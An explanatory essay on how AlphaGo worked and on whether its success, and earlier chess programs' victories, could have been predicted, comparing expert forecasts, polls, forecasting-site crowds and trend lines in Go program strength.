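# Could deep learning's successes have been predicted? AlphaGo, forecasts and theory

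## What AlphaGo did and what a guarantee would have been

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in 2017. Its strength came from deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the millions of numbers inside a many-layered network until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the victory came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible.

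Nobody had proved beforehand that AlphaGo would play well. The engineers had good reasons to try their design, but they learned how strong it was by running it. Much of what deep learning has achieved since came about in the same way, which raises the question of whether anyone could have known beforehand, and on what grounds. AlphaGo is a good case to start with because a game of Go has a clear winner and there is a numerical record of the program's progress.

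### Why exhaustive search fails at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player who surrounds enemy stones removes them, and whoever controls the larger area at the end wins. The game has no luck or hidden information, so in principle a computer could find the perfect move by following every line of play to its end and reasoning backwards. But a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes 250^150, or roughly 10^360, lines of play. Chess, with about 35 moves at each turn and 80 turns, has roughly 10^124. Many lines of play in Go pass through the same position, but even the number of distinct positions, about 10^170, far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

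Computers took much longer to master Go than chess, partly because nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position. No computer can search either game to the end, so chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position with a formula that counts pieces and a few other things. In Go, the stones are all alike, and the worth of any one of them may depend on a fight that starts fifty moves later. The size of the game does not fully explain the difficulty, since programs struggled even on a 9-by-9 board, where the tree of possible games is far smaller.

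The best programs before AlphaGo had no formula for judging a position, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more often and averages the results of the lines tried. To judge a position, a program played it out to the end many times with quick, rough moves (each playout is called a "rollout") and counted the wins. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level.

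### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, whose roles Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program. The policy network makes the tree narrower by giving each legal move a probability of being good, so the search can concentrate on a handful of moves. The value network makes it shallower by estimating who will win from a position, so the search can stop early.

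DeepMind trained the policy network first. It had 13 layers, and its input was the board and some simple facts about each point, such as how many stones a move there would capture. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. For each position, they adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the move the human had chosen. After training, its top choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the previous record. The team also found that small gains in this accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.

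A network trained only to imitate people is unlikely to become better than they are. So the team took a copy of it and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for outcomes rather than by labelled examples. The copy learned through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move it made became a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss, even if the move was a blunder in a won game or a good move in a lost one. The university lecture notes *AlphaGo* call this method crude and attribute its success to the good start the network got from human games. It also helped that the team could run a million games a day. The improved network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source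 program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

The value network learned from this stronger player's games. The team took 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and trained the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the actual result. They took only one position per game because successive positions look almost the same and share a single result, so a network trained on all of them can overfit, memorising games instead of learning to judge positions.

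At the board, the tree search joined these parts together. For each candidate move *a* the search keeps two running figures: *N*(*a*), the number of times it has tried the move, and *Q*(*a*), the average result of those tries. In the simplified version that the lecture notes give, the search next tries whichever move has the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + η × *P*(*a*) / (1 + *N*(*a*)),

where *P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the move and η is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose η is 5. Move A has an average result of 0.50, a probability of 0.40 and 99 tries behind it, so its score is 0.50 + 2/100 = 0.52. Move B has a slightly worse average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.30, but only 9 tries, so it scores 0.45 + 1.5/10 = 0.60, and the search turns to B. If B's average has not improved after another twenty tries, its score falls to 0.50 and the search goes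 back to A.

Whenever a simulated line of play reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated the position with both the value network and one fast rollout, and averaged the two results. It then included this value in the running average for each move that had led there. After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

The team settled much of this by trial. With the value network alone, AlphaGo was already stronger than every other Go program and stronger than AlphaGo with rollouts alone. An equal mix of value network and rollouts was better still. The self-play version of the policy network easily beat the imitative version head to head, yet surprisingly, AlphaGo as a whole played better when the search used the weaker, imitative one. The team conjectured that self-play had tuned the network to the single best move, while human players spread their choices over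 more moves and so give the search more options to explore. The value network, however, was better when it was built on the stronger version's games, and nobody had derived either result beforehand.

### The matches, and how to read an Elo rating

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs. It then played Fan Hui, the European champion, behind closed doors in London on 5–9 October 2015, and won all five games. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. Fan was a 2-dan professional (the highest rank is 9-dan). Before then, no program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. AlphaGo went on to beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, and Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen in May 2017.

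| Version | Opponent | Result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master, published October 2017 | 89–11 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a program that began with random play, used a single network in place of the earlier two, and did without rollouts. A network that searches ahead picks better moves than the same network without search, so the team trained the network to predict the moves its own search chose and the winner of each game. The better network then improved the search, and the cycle repeated. After three days the program won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee, and after 40 days it won 89–11 against the version that had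 played Ke Jie. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human moves for comparison. That network remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

The last column of the table gives Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players gives the expected score. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the expected score per game is

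*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 per game. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89. This agreement is more a consistency check than a successful forecast, because the ratings themselves come from games among such programs. An Elo rating is also an average over the opponents a player has met, so a program with a very high rating may still have a weakness that none of them has found.

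### What a guarantee would have been

A guarantee is a statement about a system's performance proved from stated assumptions rather than learned by running the system. Exhaustive search has such a guarantee, because a program that could follow every continuation would play perfectly. The proof starts at the end of a game, where the rules determine who has won. One move earlier, the player to move picks a winning ending if one exists. The same reasoning can be repeated back to the empty board. The guarantee holds against any opponent, but nobody can build such a program.

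AlphaGo was practical because it gave up that guarantee. If the policy network assigns a move a tiny probability, the search may barely explore it, even when the move is important. AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game when Lee played an unexpected 78th move and went on to win. Three months later, Aja Huang of the DeepMind team explained that the networks had not rated the move as likely, so the search had not prepared a proper reply. AlphaGo's 99.8% record against other programs did not rule out such a failure, because it measured performance only in the positions that had come up in those games.

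A guarantee for AlphaGo would have had to be about its distance from perfect play, since no set of mathematical assumptions describes Lee Sedol. It might have been that, with a network of a given size, a given number of training games and a given number of simulations per move, the program would turn a winning position into a losing one in at most one game in a hundred. Predicting the match would still have required knowing how often the best humans make that mistake, which nobody could measure without knowing perfect play.

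Another difficulty is that theorems usually cover the worst case, the hardest problem their assumptions allow, rather than the problems people meet in practice. One could invent games for a 19-by-19 board in which no network could learn how the winner depends on the stones. A theorem that also covers those games can guarantee very little about any game it covers. Go turned out to be much easier to learn than those games, but people did not know that in advance.

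### Other ways of knowing in advance, and what each can answer

People often predict things without proofs. One way is to train several small versions of a system, find a formula that links their performance to their size or training data, and use it to calculate how well a large version will perform. DeepMind had data that could have been used to find such a formula. It tested policy networks of four different widths at various stages of training, and plotted the whole program's win rate against its policy network's accuracy at predicting human moves. By fitting a curve to those points, the team could have estimated roughly how much another percentage point of accuracy would raise the win rate. But researchers can only make this kind of forecast once the method exists and works on a small scale.

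Extrapolating a trend requires less knowledge, because a forecaster can plot the strength of the best programs year by year and extend the line without knowing how future programs will work. This assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. A new method can break the trend, and so can a company that suddenly spends far more than anyone had before.

An expert can also forecast by judgement, weighing the evidence and naming a date or a probability. The prediction of at least ten more years, which Silver and Hassabis report in their 2016 announcement, was a forecast of this kind. Judgement can take account of facts that no curve contains, such as an unusually able team having just taken up the problem. But it is hard to check, because forecasters leave most of their reasoning unstated.

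People may want to know in advance whether a method will work, how well it will work, or by when. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. Exhaustive search would play Go perfectly, but it would take too long ever to be usable. A trend line may correctly predict the year of a victory without indicating which method will achieve it.

After DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, the public knew that a program could beat a professional, but not how strong the program was. Some people who studied the October games found mistakes in them and expected Lee Sedol to win the next match. By DeepMind's ratings, the version that played Lee was 595 points stronger than the one they had studied, which implies an expected score of about 97% against that earlier version.

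The date is the hardest of the three for theory to predict, because it depends on things outside mathematics. DeepMind's project began around 2014. If nobody had started until 2018, the victory would have come later, even though every theorem about networks and search would have been the same.

### Why explaining is easier than predicting

AlphaGo's success is easy to explain now, but the explanation would not have let someone in 2013 predict it, partly because some of the premises were themselves discoveries. The explanation, which may well be true, is that Go positions are full of recurring shapes that a network can learn to recognise, the search corrects many of the network's mistakes, and self-play supplies as many games as the available computing power allows. Its central premise is that a network can estimate the winner from any position. People had believed this was impossible, according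 to Silver and Hassabis, and the AlphaGo experiment itself showed that it could be done.

Explanations made afterwards are also very flexible. When the weaker of the two policy networks worked better in the search, a sensible explanation was that human moves are more varied. If the stronger network had worked better, the explanation would have been even more obvious. The value network did work better when trained on the stronger player's games, and nobody found that puzzling. Explanations that can fit either result don't help predict which one will occur.

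Sometimes the explanation is wrong about what mattered, and only a later experiment shows it. AlphaGo Zero trained without the 30 million human moves and was stronger than AlphaGo, although in 2016 it was natural to give those moves a large share of the credit because the rest of the training built on them. Huang's account of the fourth game seems sounder, but nobody could have used it on the morning of 13 March to predict that AlphaGo would lose that game.

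We can also predict something without explaining it. The Elo formula forecasts match scores well but doesn't explain why one player is better than another.

A reasonable test for any explanation of AlphaGo's success is whether someone could have written it before October 2015, using only public information, in a form that the matches could have proved wrong. By the end of 2014, researchers had published a forerunner of AlphaGo's policy network. It learned only from human games and, without any search, played about as well as a leading tree-search program that simulated two million positions per move. A reader of that result could have reasoned that the network and the search together would be stronger than either alone, but would have had to guess how much stronger.

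## What experts said about chess and Go before the machines won

Most of the Go forecasts that people now quote predate that result. The forecasters had also seen computers take forty years to win at chess after the first confident prediction, and many had learned to distrust predictions that a win would come soon.

### Chess

Herbert Simon made the first famous forecast on 14 November 1957, when he told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon and Newell published the speech as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The two had helped write an early chess program at the RAND Corporation. A chess player who had read about the program believed that the forecast rested on it, and he laughed (Chess Programming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry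 Kasparov, in May 1997, about thirty years after Simon's deadline. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts back to their sources, suggests that some of the optimism came from a belief that whoever solved chess would nearly have solved intelligence in general.

In August 1968 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, lost a friendly game to the Scottish champion, David Levy, at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy had easily beaten an existing program a few weeks before and thought McCarthy had no idea how complex chess was. He offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary. Levy describes how the bet grew in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Donald Michie, who ran the University of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, immediately took half of the £500. Seymour Papert,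 another AI pioneer, wanted to bet that a program would win within five years, but Levy told him that would be unfair and gave him ten. The total eventually reached £1,250.

Levy won the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 by 3½–1½, mostly by making slow moves whose point lay further ahead than the program, Chess 4.7, could search. He lost only the game in which he chose to play sharp tactics. McCarthy sent his cheque with a letter saying he didn't mind losing. McCarthy had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, but the programs that had become strong were the "brute force" ones, which examined enormous numbers of positions with little understanding of any of them. Levy won a second bet in 1984, then lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, at the end of 1989. McCarthy's prediction was therefore between six and eleven years too early.

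Levy's other chess forecasts are harder to score because they disagree with one another. In February 2016, in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he described most of his public predictions as "spot on" and recalled an article from the 1980s that named 1997, the correct year, as the first in which a program would beat a reigning champion in a match. But in 1973 he had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* sets that remark beside a 1979 interview in which he had completely changed his mind. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet discussion among chess players, adds two more dates. In 1986 Levy extended a graph of programs' ratings and arrived at 1994, three years too early (this may be the article he remembered as naming 1997). In a poll three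 years later he said 2014, which was seventeen years too late.

The 1989 poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton is the closest thing in either game to a proper sample of expert opinion. The median answer for when a computer would defeat the world champion was about 2000, only three years late. The mean was 2005, excluding answers of "never", which at least one person gave. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Thought and later Deep Blue, said 1994. People attending a computer chess championship were not a random sample, and the question was ambiguous because "defeat" could mean winning a game or a match. One reader who saw the question in 1993 guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 and the match a year later.

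Knowing more did not always make forecasts more accurate. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, gave 2000 as his date for a machine victory in the 1989 poll. By 1993 he had moved it to 2010–2020, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Hyatt had spent a couple of years trying to get his program to judge whether a passed pawn with no neighbouring pawns to protect it would win or lose a game. He could usually tell by looking, but the program couldn't search far enough to find out, and he doubted that general rules of thumb would be enough for a machine to beat Kasparov.

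Ken Thompson, co-inventor of the Unix operating system and builder of the chess machine Belle, also predicted too late a date. By his own account, around 1980 someone asked the participants at a computer chess championship when a machine would beat the world champion. The others were very optimistic, but he said 2011, which was fourteen years too late. He may have had a technical reason, since a post from the following year, mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, cites him for the view that brute force might have reached its limit. Hsu came to believe the opposite because measurements showed that a program gained 200 to 300 rating points for each extra half-move it looked ahead.

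In 1989 a newspaper columnist complained in *'Deep Thought' in chess* that the programmers' predictions had been wildly optimistic and that every chess writer who had said "never" had also been wrong.

### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" (repeated in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). Hut added that it might take even longer. People usually justified such forecasts by arguing that the best Go programs could not yet beat a typical novice. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later, so Hut's estimate was at least eighty years too long.

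Hsu made the most detailed forecast, arguing in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that engineers could build a champion-level Go machine within ten years using Deep Blue's brute-force method. Deep Blue typically looked 12 half-moves ahead. With 200 legal moves at each turn, looking that far ahead in Go means about 200^12, or 4 × 10^27, lines of play. Two shortcuts make this manageable. One drops a move as soon as another is clearly better, and the other drops a line if a player would still stand well after passing a turn. By Hsu's estimate, together they cut the effective number of choices per turn to about the fourth root of 200, or less than 4. This shrinks the search to roughly 200^3, or 8 million, positions.

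Judging those positions was harder, because a program must work out which groups of stones will survive before it can count territory. Hsu allowed for examining up to a million further positions for each judgement, and proposed to stay within that limit by storing and reusing the results of local fights. He expected a hundredfold gain each from faster chips, more chips in parallel, and ten more years of progress in chip-making, which together would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Finally, he assumed that top Go players look about as far ahead as top chess players.

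AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, within Hsu's ten years, but it used Monte Carlo tree search. Hsu had written that Monte Carlo techniques would not play a significant part in a machine that could beat the best humans. Numenware's blog reply to him, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, called Monte Carlo the most promising direction and was closer to the truth about the method. Nobody built Hsu's machine, so AlphaGo's win did not refute his engineering. Judged on dates alone, Hsu would be one of the best forecasters in either game, but a correct date is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

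The most quoted forecast is from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, then one of the strongest Go programs. In March 2014 his program beat a professional with a four-stone head start, and a writer for Wired asked him when a machine would win without one. He answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added, "But I do not like to make predictions," as quoted in Infoproc's blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014). His estimate was about eight years too late. One commenter on the post asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go, though he didn't expect the result to match the best programs. Another thought ten years was about right but hard to predict, since so little money went into Go research.

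Other specialists expected computers to master Go sooner. In July 2014 IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* reported that Jonathan Schaeffer, who had worked on game-playing programs for decades, found it plausible that a computer would soon beat Go's grand masters. Ten years earlier he had thought he would not live to see it. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, was asked about Go at a conference in 2015 and said it would take five years at most. He was right, but *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) published his forecast only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

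| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** (champion lost a match in 1997) | | | |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Within ten years | 1967 | 30 years early |
| Thompson, about 1980 | 2011 | 2011 | 14 years late |
| Levy, 1986 | From a graph of ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Poll of 43 people, 1989 | Median answer | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Levy, 1989 | In the same poll | 2014 | 17 years late |
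| Hyatt, 1993 | 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |
| **Go** (Lee Sedol lost in 2016) | | | |
| Hut, 1997 | A hundred years or longer | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
| Levy, some time after 1994 | About 2035 | 2035 | 19 years late |
| Hsu, 2007 | Possible within ten years | By 2017 | Right date, different method |
| Coulom, 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 | 8 years late |
| Bowling, 2015 | At most five years | By 2020 | Right |

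### The show of hands in 2012

On 15 and 16 June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery held an event in San Francisco to celebrate the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. More than thirty winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, took part, and ACM (2012) put the audience at over a thousand. During one panel, the moderator asked Thompson first when computers would beat people at Go. Thompson told his story about the chess championship, where everybody but him had been far too optimistic, and was very pessimistic about Go. The moderator then polled the room, counting down in steps of ten years. One man stood up at "less than ten years", and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years and nine months later.

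The show of hands can't tell us whether any of the 33 Turing Award winners foresaw AlphaGo's win, because nobody counted their hands separately and they were a small minority of the crowd. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they thought the answer was "never" or didn't want to guess in public. Most of the laureates had won their prizes for work in areas such as cryptography and programming languages, and had no special knowledge of Go.

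The wording was also a problem, because "ninety years" could mean "within ninety years" or "about ninety years from now". Someone who expected a win in eight years should have raised a hand at every step on the first reading, but only near the end on the second. The reactions in the room when new hands went up partway through suggest that people were using both readings. Someone who expected a win in eight years might even have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten", thinking the last option meant something much sooner. People who were unsure may also have been influenced by a famous pioneer of computer chess, who had just explained that optimists get these predictions wrong.

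The people in the room were probably too pessimistic, since more than one would have volunteered, even in response to a confusing question, if many had expected a win within a few years. But we can't tell from a show of hands how pessimistic they were, or how much of that was due to Thompson.

### What the crowds said once the match was near

Forecasting websites leave a better record because they attach dated probabilities to a written question. In Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), 571 people forecast the result of the five-game match. The question opened on 2 February, and a week later the crowd began to favour AlphaGo. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, and forecasters on Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. The final figure on Good Judgment Open was 98%, but the question closed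 on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won the first two games.

The 65% forecast was better than a coin toss, but a single match can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. They also had much less information than DeepMind, which could play its current program against the October version. Lee said he had heard that the program was surprisingly strong but was confident of winning this time. Brundage was more confident in AlphaGo than the crowd was. He took DeepMind's published figures on how AlphaGo's rating rose with more processors and extrapolated from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes. He got a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's own, without assuming any improvement to the program itself. He added that Hassabis, who could see the internal results, seemed confident, and concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

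Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) ended at 90% with 131 forecasters, but that figure is little evidence of what people expected when the question opened on 22 December 2015, before the public knew that AlphaGo had beaten anyone. The question closed on 1 March 2016, so forecasters had almost five weeks after the announcement of the Fan Hui result to enter or change their numbers. That result didn't settle the question, which required a win during 2016, but it made one far more likely. Even a low figure in December would not have meant that forecasters thought the victory was decades away, since someone who confidently expected it in 2018 should have given a low probability for 2016.

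### Levy's argument and the premise that failed

Levy correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994, and afterward he said repeatedly that a program of world-champion strength would arrive around 2035. He explained his reasons clearly enough that we can see where they went wrong.

Levy began with the number of possible moves in Go, which is so large that a program has to rely on judging positions. Strong players can do this, but they often can't explain how. They will say that one side's stones have "better shape", and other strong players understand, but nobody can turn the phrase into numbers for a programmer. Levy asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge from experts.

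Most of this was true in 2016 and still is. But Levy also assumed, though he hardly stated it, that an expert's knowledge can get into a program only if the expert first puts it into words. That assumption was wrong. AlphaGo's policy network learned from strong players' moves without anyone having to ask the players to explain them. Their games contained their judgement, even if they could not have described it. AlphaGo Zero later learned without using experts' games.

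Chess should have made people suspicious of this argument. Hyatt had much the same worry about the passed pawn, because he could judge the position but could not tell the program how to do it. In 1979 Levy also spoke of a chess master's undefinable sixth sense, but he expected computing power alone to overcome it, and it did. He thought, with some reason, that computing power alone would not be enough for Go, and he concluded that no other method would work either.

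Researchers had already made some progress on two other approaches. Monte Carlo programs did not need expert judgement, and in 2009 one of them, Fuego, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun in an even game on the small 9-by-9 board. Researchers had also used reinforcement learning to tune the scoring formulas of chess programs. In a 2012 book on reinforcement learning, the editors considered doing the same for Go, in a passage that Floris den Hengst later found. They thought the method hardly suitable because the value function, the estimate of who will win from each position, was so hard to represent and learn. They added that a method that could learn such a function accurately and still evaluate positions quickly would be an interesting goal. This describes AlphaGo's value network fairly well, but they gave no date and did not know whether anyone could build one. Their doubt was better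 founded than Levy's because it concerned the right obstacle, and only an experiment could have settled it.

Levy gave a different explanation. "Well, I was wrong," he wrote, and said he had not allowed for Hassabis deciding to take on Go. This explains part of the error in the date. Coulom and most of his rivals worked alone or in very small groups, while Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on DeepMind's team. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. According to Brundage, game-AI specialists at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Ten years might have been a sensible forecast if the field had carried on as before, but few of the forecasters said whether they were assuming that.

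### How far to trust a collection of quotations

Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the future of computer Go. The familiar claim that experts thought the victory was at least ten years away therefore rests on remarks that people happened to record and repeat. A journalist writing about AlphaGo has much more reason to quote the hundred-year forecast than to look for someone who correctly predicted five years.

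Forecasts also come to sound more certain as people repeat them. Coulom said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. Big Think's summary of the Wired article changed this to "Experts predict" and made ten years the minimum. Silver and Hassabis used almost the same words in 2016. They may have meant other experts, but they named none. Muehlhauser found similar distortions in the record of early AI. A magazine in 1970 quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

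Bowling's answer shows that the victory did not surprise everyone, and Coulom's shows that it came early even for someone who knew the field very well. But a few quotations can't establish what the typical expert expected in 2014, or whether those who got the date right were skilful or lucky. To learn that, someone would have had to ask a group of people chosen beforehand the same clearly worded question, and ask for probabilities instead of a single year. The Edmonton poll met only part of that standard, but its median was still much more accurate than most of the famous chess forecasts.

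Brundage thought it was a mistake to rely on gut feelings when people could have plotted the strength of Go programs. The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita did plot it in 2011, and he expected a superhuman program in about four years.

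## What the trend lines in Go strength showed

Yamashita knew the field from writing his own Go program, Aya. Chessprogramming wiki's *Hiroshi Yamashita* lists it alongside his champion program for shogi, or Japanese chess. His forecast was off by only a year. Brundage reports the forecast but not the calculation behind it, though anyone could have made a similar one from public records.

### Strength in stones

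Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the number of stones the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and each rank is worth about one stone. Professional ranks are closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional rank as a third of a stone and treats a 9-dan professional as equal to an amateur 9 dan, so a program's amateur rank shows roughly how far it is below the top professionals.

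The most convenient record comes from KGS, an internet server that ranks people and programs by their results. For most of this period the leading program there was Zen, which the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima began around 2005. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan at the start of 2012. For comparison, only 105 people who played rated games in the United States in 2011 were 6 dan or higher.

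### A forecast from March 2012

The straight line that best fits Zen's four ranks rises by 1.3 dan a year. To predict a date from that rate, a forecaster also needs to know how far Zen was from the top professionals. American Go E-Journal (2012) reported that on 17 March 2012 Zen, running on a cluster of four PCs, beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a five-stone handicap and then with a four-stone handicap. The gap was therefore at most about five stones. Dividing 5 by 1.3 gives 3.8 years, which puts equality with the top professionals in January 2016, two months before AlphaGo beat Lee.

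The agreement is so close partly by luck. A gap of four stones would have given a date of spring 2015. Some readers of the blog post argued that 5 dan on KGS was only about 3 dan in Europe, which would make the gap six stones and the date late 2016. The pace of the games matters too, because Zen was about a stone stronger in fast games than in slow ones. Two games against one professional are also weak evidence for any estimate.

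The slope has better support. computer-go.info lists public games between people and leading programs. In August 2008, a program called MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. Zen's four-stone win came three years and seven months later, so the handicap had shrunk by about 1.4 stones a year. The hardware had also shrunk, from MoGo's 800-node supercomputer to Zen's four PCs.

Ordinary Go players made forecasts of this kind for fun. In a poll in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (Spight and others, 2011), 19 of 30 voters expected a program to hold 6 dan within a year. Zen did so in fast games nine months later. In the follow-up thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), 22 of 27 voters expected 7 dan within two years, but it took almost four.

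### The slowdown, and where to start the line

After the Takemiya games, the handicap stopped falling. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a barrier at four stones that lasted from 2012 to 2015. Zen could beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap but lost with three. In March 2015 Chikun Cho, a 9-dan professional, lost to one leading program after giving it four stones, then beat another after giving it three. That spring the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (人工知能学会, 2015) wrote on a poster for a public game that shogi programs already matched professionals, while Go programs were only about amateur 5 or 6 dan. Zen received three stones in that game and lost to a 2-dan professional.

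Suppose a forecaster had redone the calculation in September 2015, a month before Fan Hui's match. Zen had reached 6 dan in March 2012 and no program had yet reached 7 dan, so programs had gained less than one dan in three and a half years. At that rate, closing a gap of four stones would take at least another fourteen years. The forecaster could instead have measured from MoGo's win in 2008 and found a gain of five stones in seven years, a rate that would close the gap in 2021. Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years", made in the middle of the slowdown, looks more reasonable compared with these projections than with what happened.

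Longer records give different dates. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, although the early part of that record rests on educated guesses by a programmer and a Go wiki. At that rate, the four stones left at the end of 2013 would have taken until the end of 2017.

Forecasters could have extrapolated a trend even in 1997, the year of Hut's hundred-year forecast. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat young players, later trainee professionals, at smaller and smaller handicaps. A program won with 17 stones in 1991 and another with 11 in 1997, an improvement of one stone a year. The trainees were about amateur 6 dan, three stones below the top, so programs had 14 stones left to gain and at that rate would match the top players in 2011. That date was five years too early,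 while Hut's forecast was more than eighty years too late.

| Last data used | Record | Gain per year | Remaining gap | Year of equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | Ing prizes since 1991 | 1 stone | 14 stones | 2011 |
| March 2012 | Zen's KGS ranks since 2009 | 1.3 stones | 5 stones | 2016 |
| December 2013 | Grace's three-decade rate | 1 stone | 4 stones | 2017 |
| September 2015 | Handicaps since 2008 | 0.7 stones | 4 stones | 2021 |
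| September 2015 | KGS ranks since 2012 | Under 0.3 stones | 4 stones | 2029 or later |

A forecaster cannot tell from the data which of these rows to believe. The two forecasts made in September 2015, with the most information, have the largest errors. The row that comes closest uses only four points, so these rows don't show that long records are safer than short ones.

The early measurements were also much less reliable than they look. In 1997 HandTalk beat trainees who gave it 11 stones, which put it at around 6 kyu. The following year a 5-kyu amateur who had studied its weaknesses over many games gave it 17 stones and won, which would put it at around 22 kyu. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Nick Wedd, who maintains computer-go.info, thinks the practice mattered more. Monte Carlo programs were harder to exploit this way because their play is partly random,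 so the record from 2008 onwards is more reliable.

### Neural networks before AlphaGo

The most useful evidence of late 2014 came from neural networks that predicted experts' moves, and no graph of playing strength showed it. That December, Clark and Storkey published a network that predicted an expert's next move 41–44% of the time, better than earlier methods. Ten days later a team that included DeepMind researchers reached 55%, as Lee and colleagues recount. Clark and Storkey's network also played complete games, and without any search it won 86% of them against GNU Go, a traditional search program, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The wiki also lists a headline from that month in which MIT Technology Review announced that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players.

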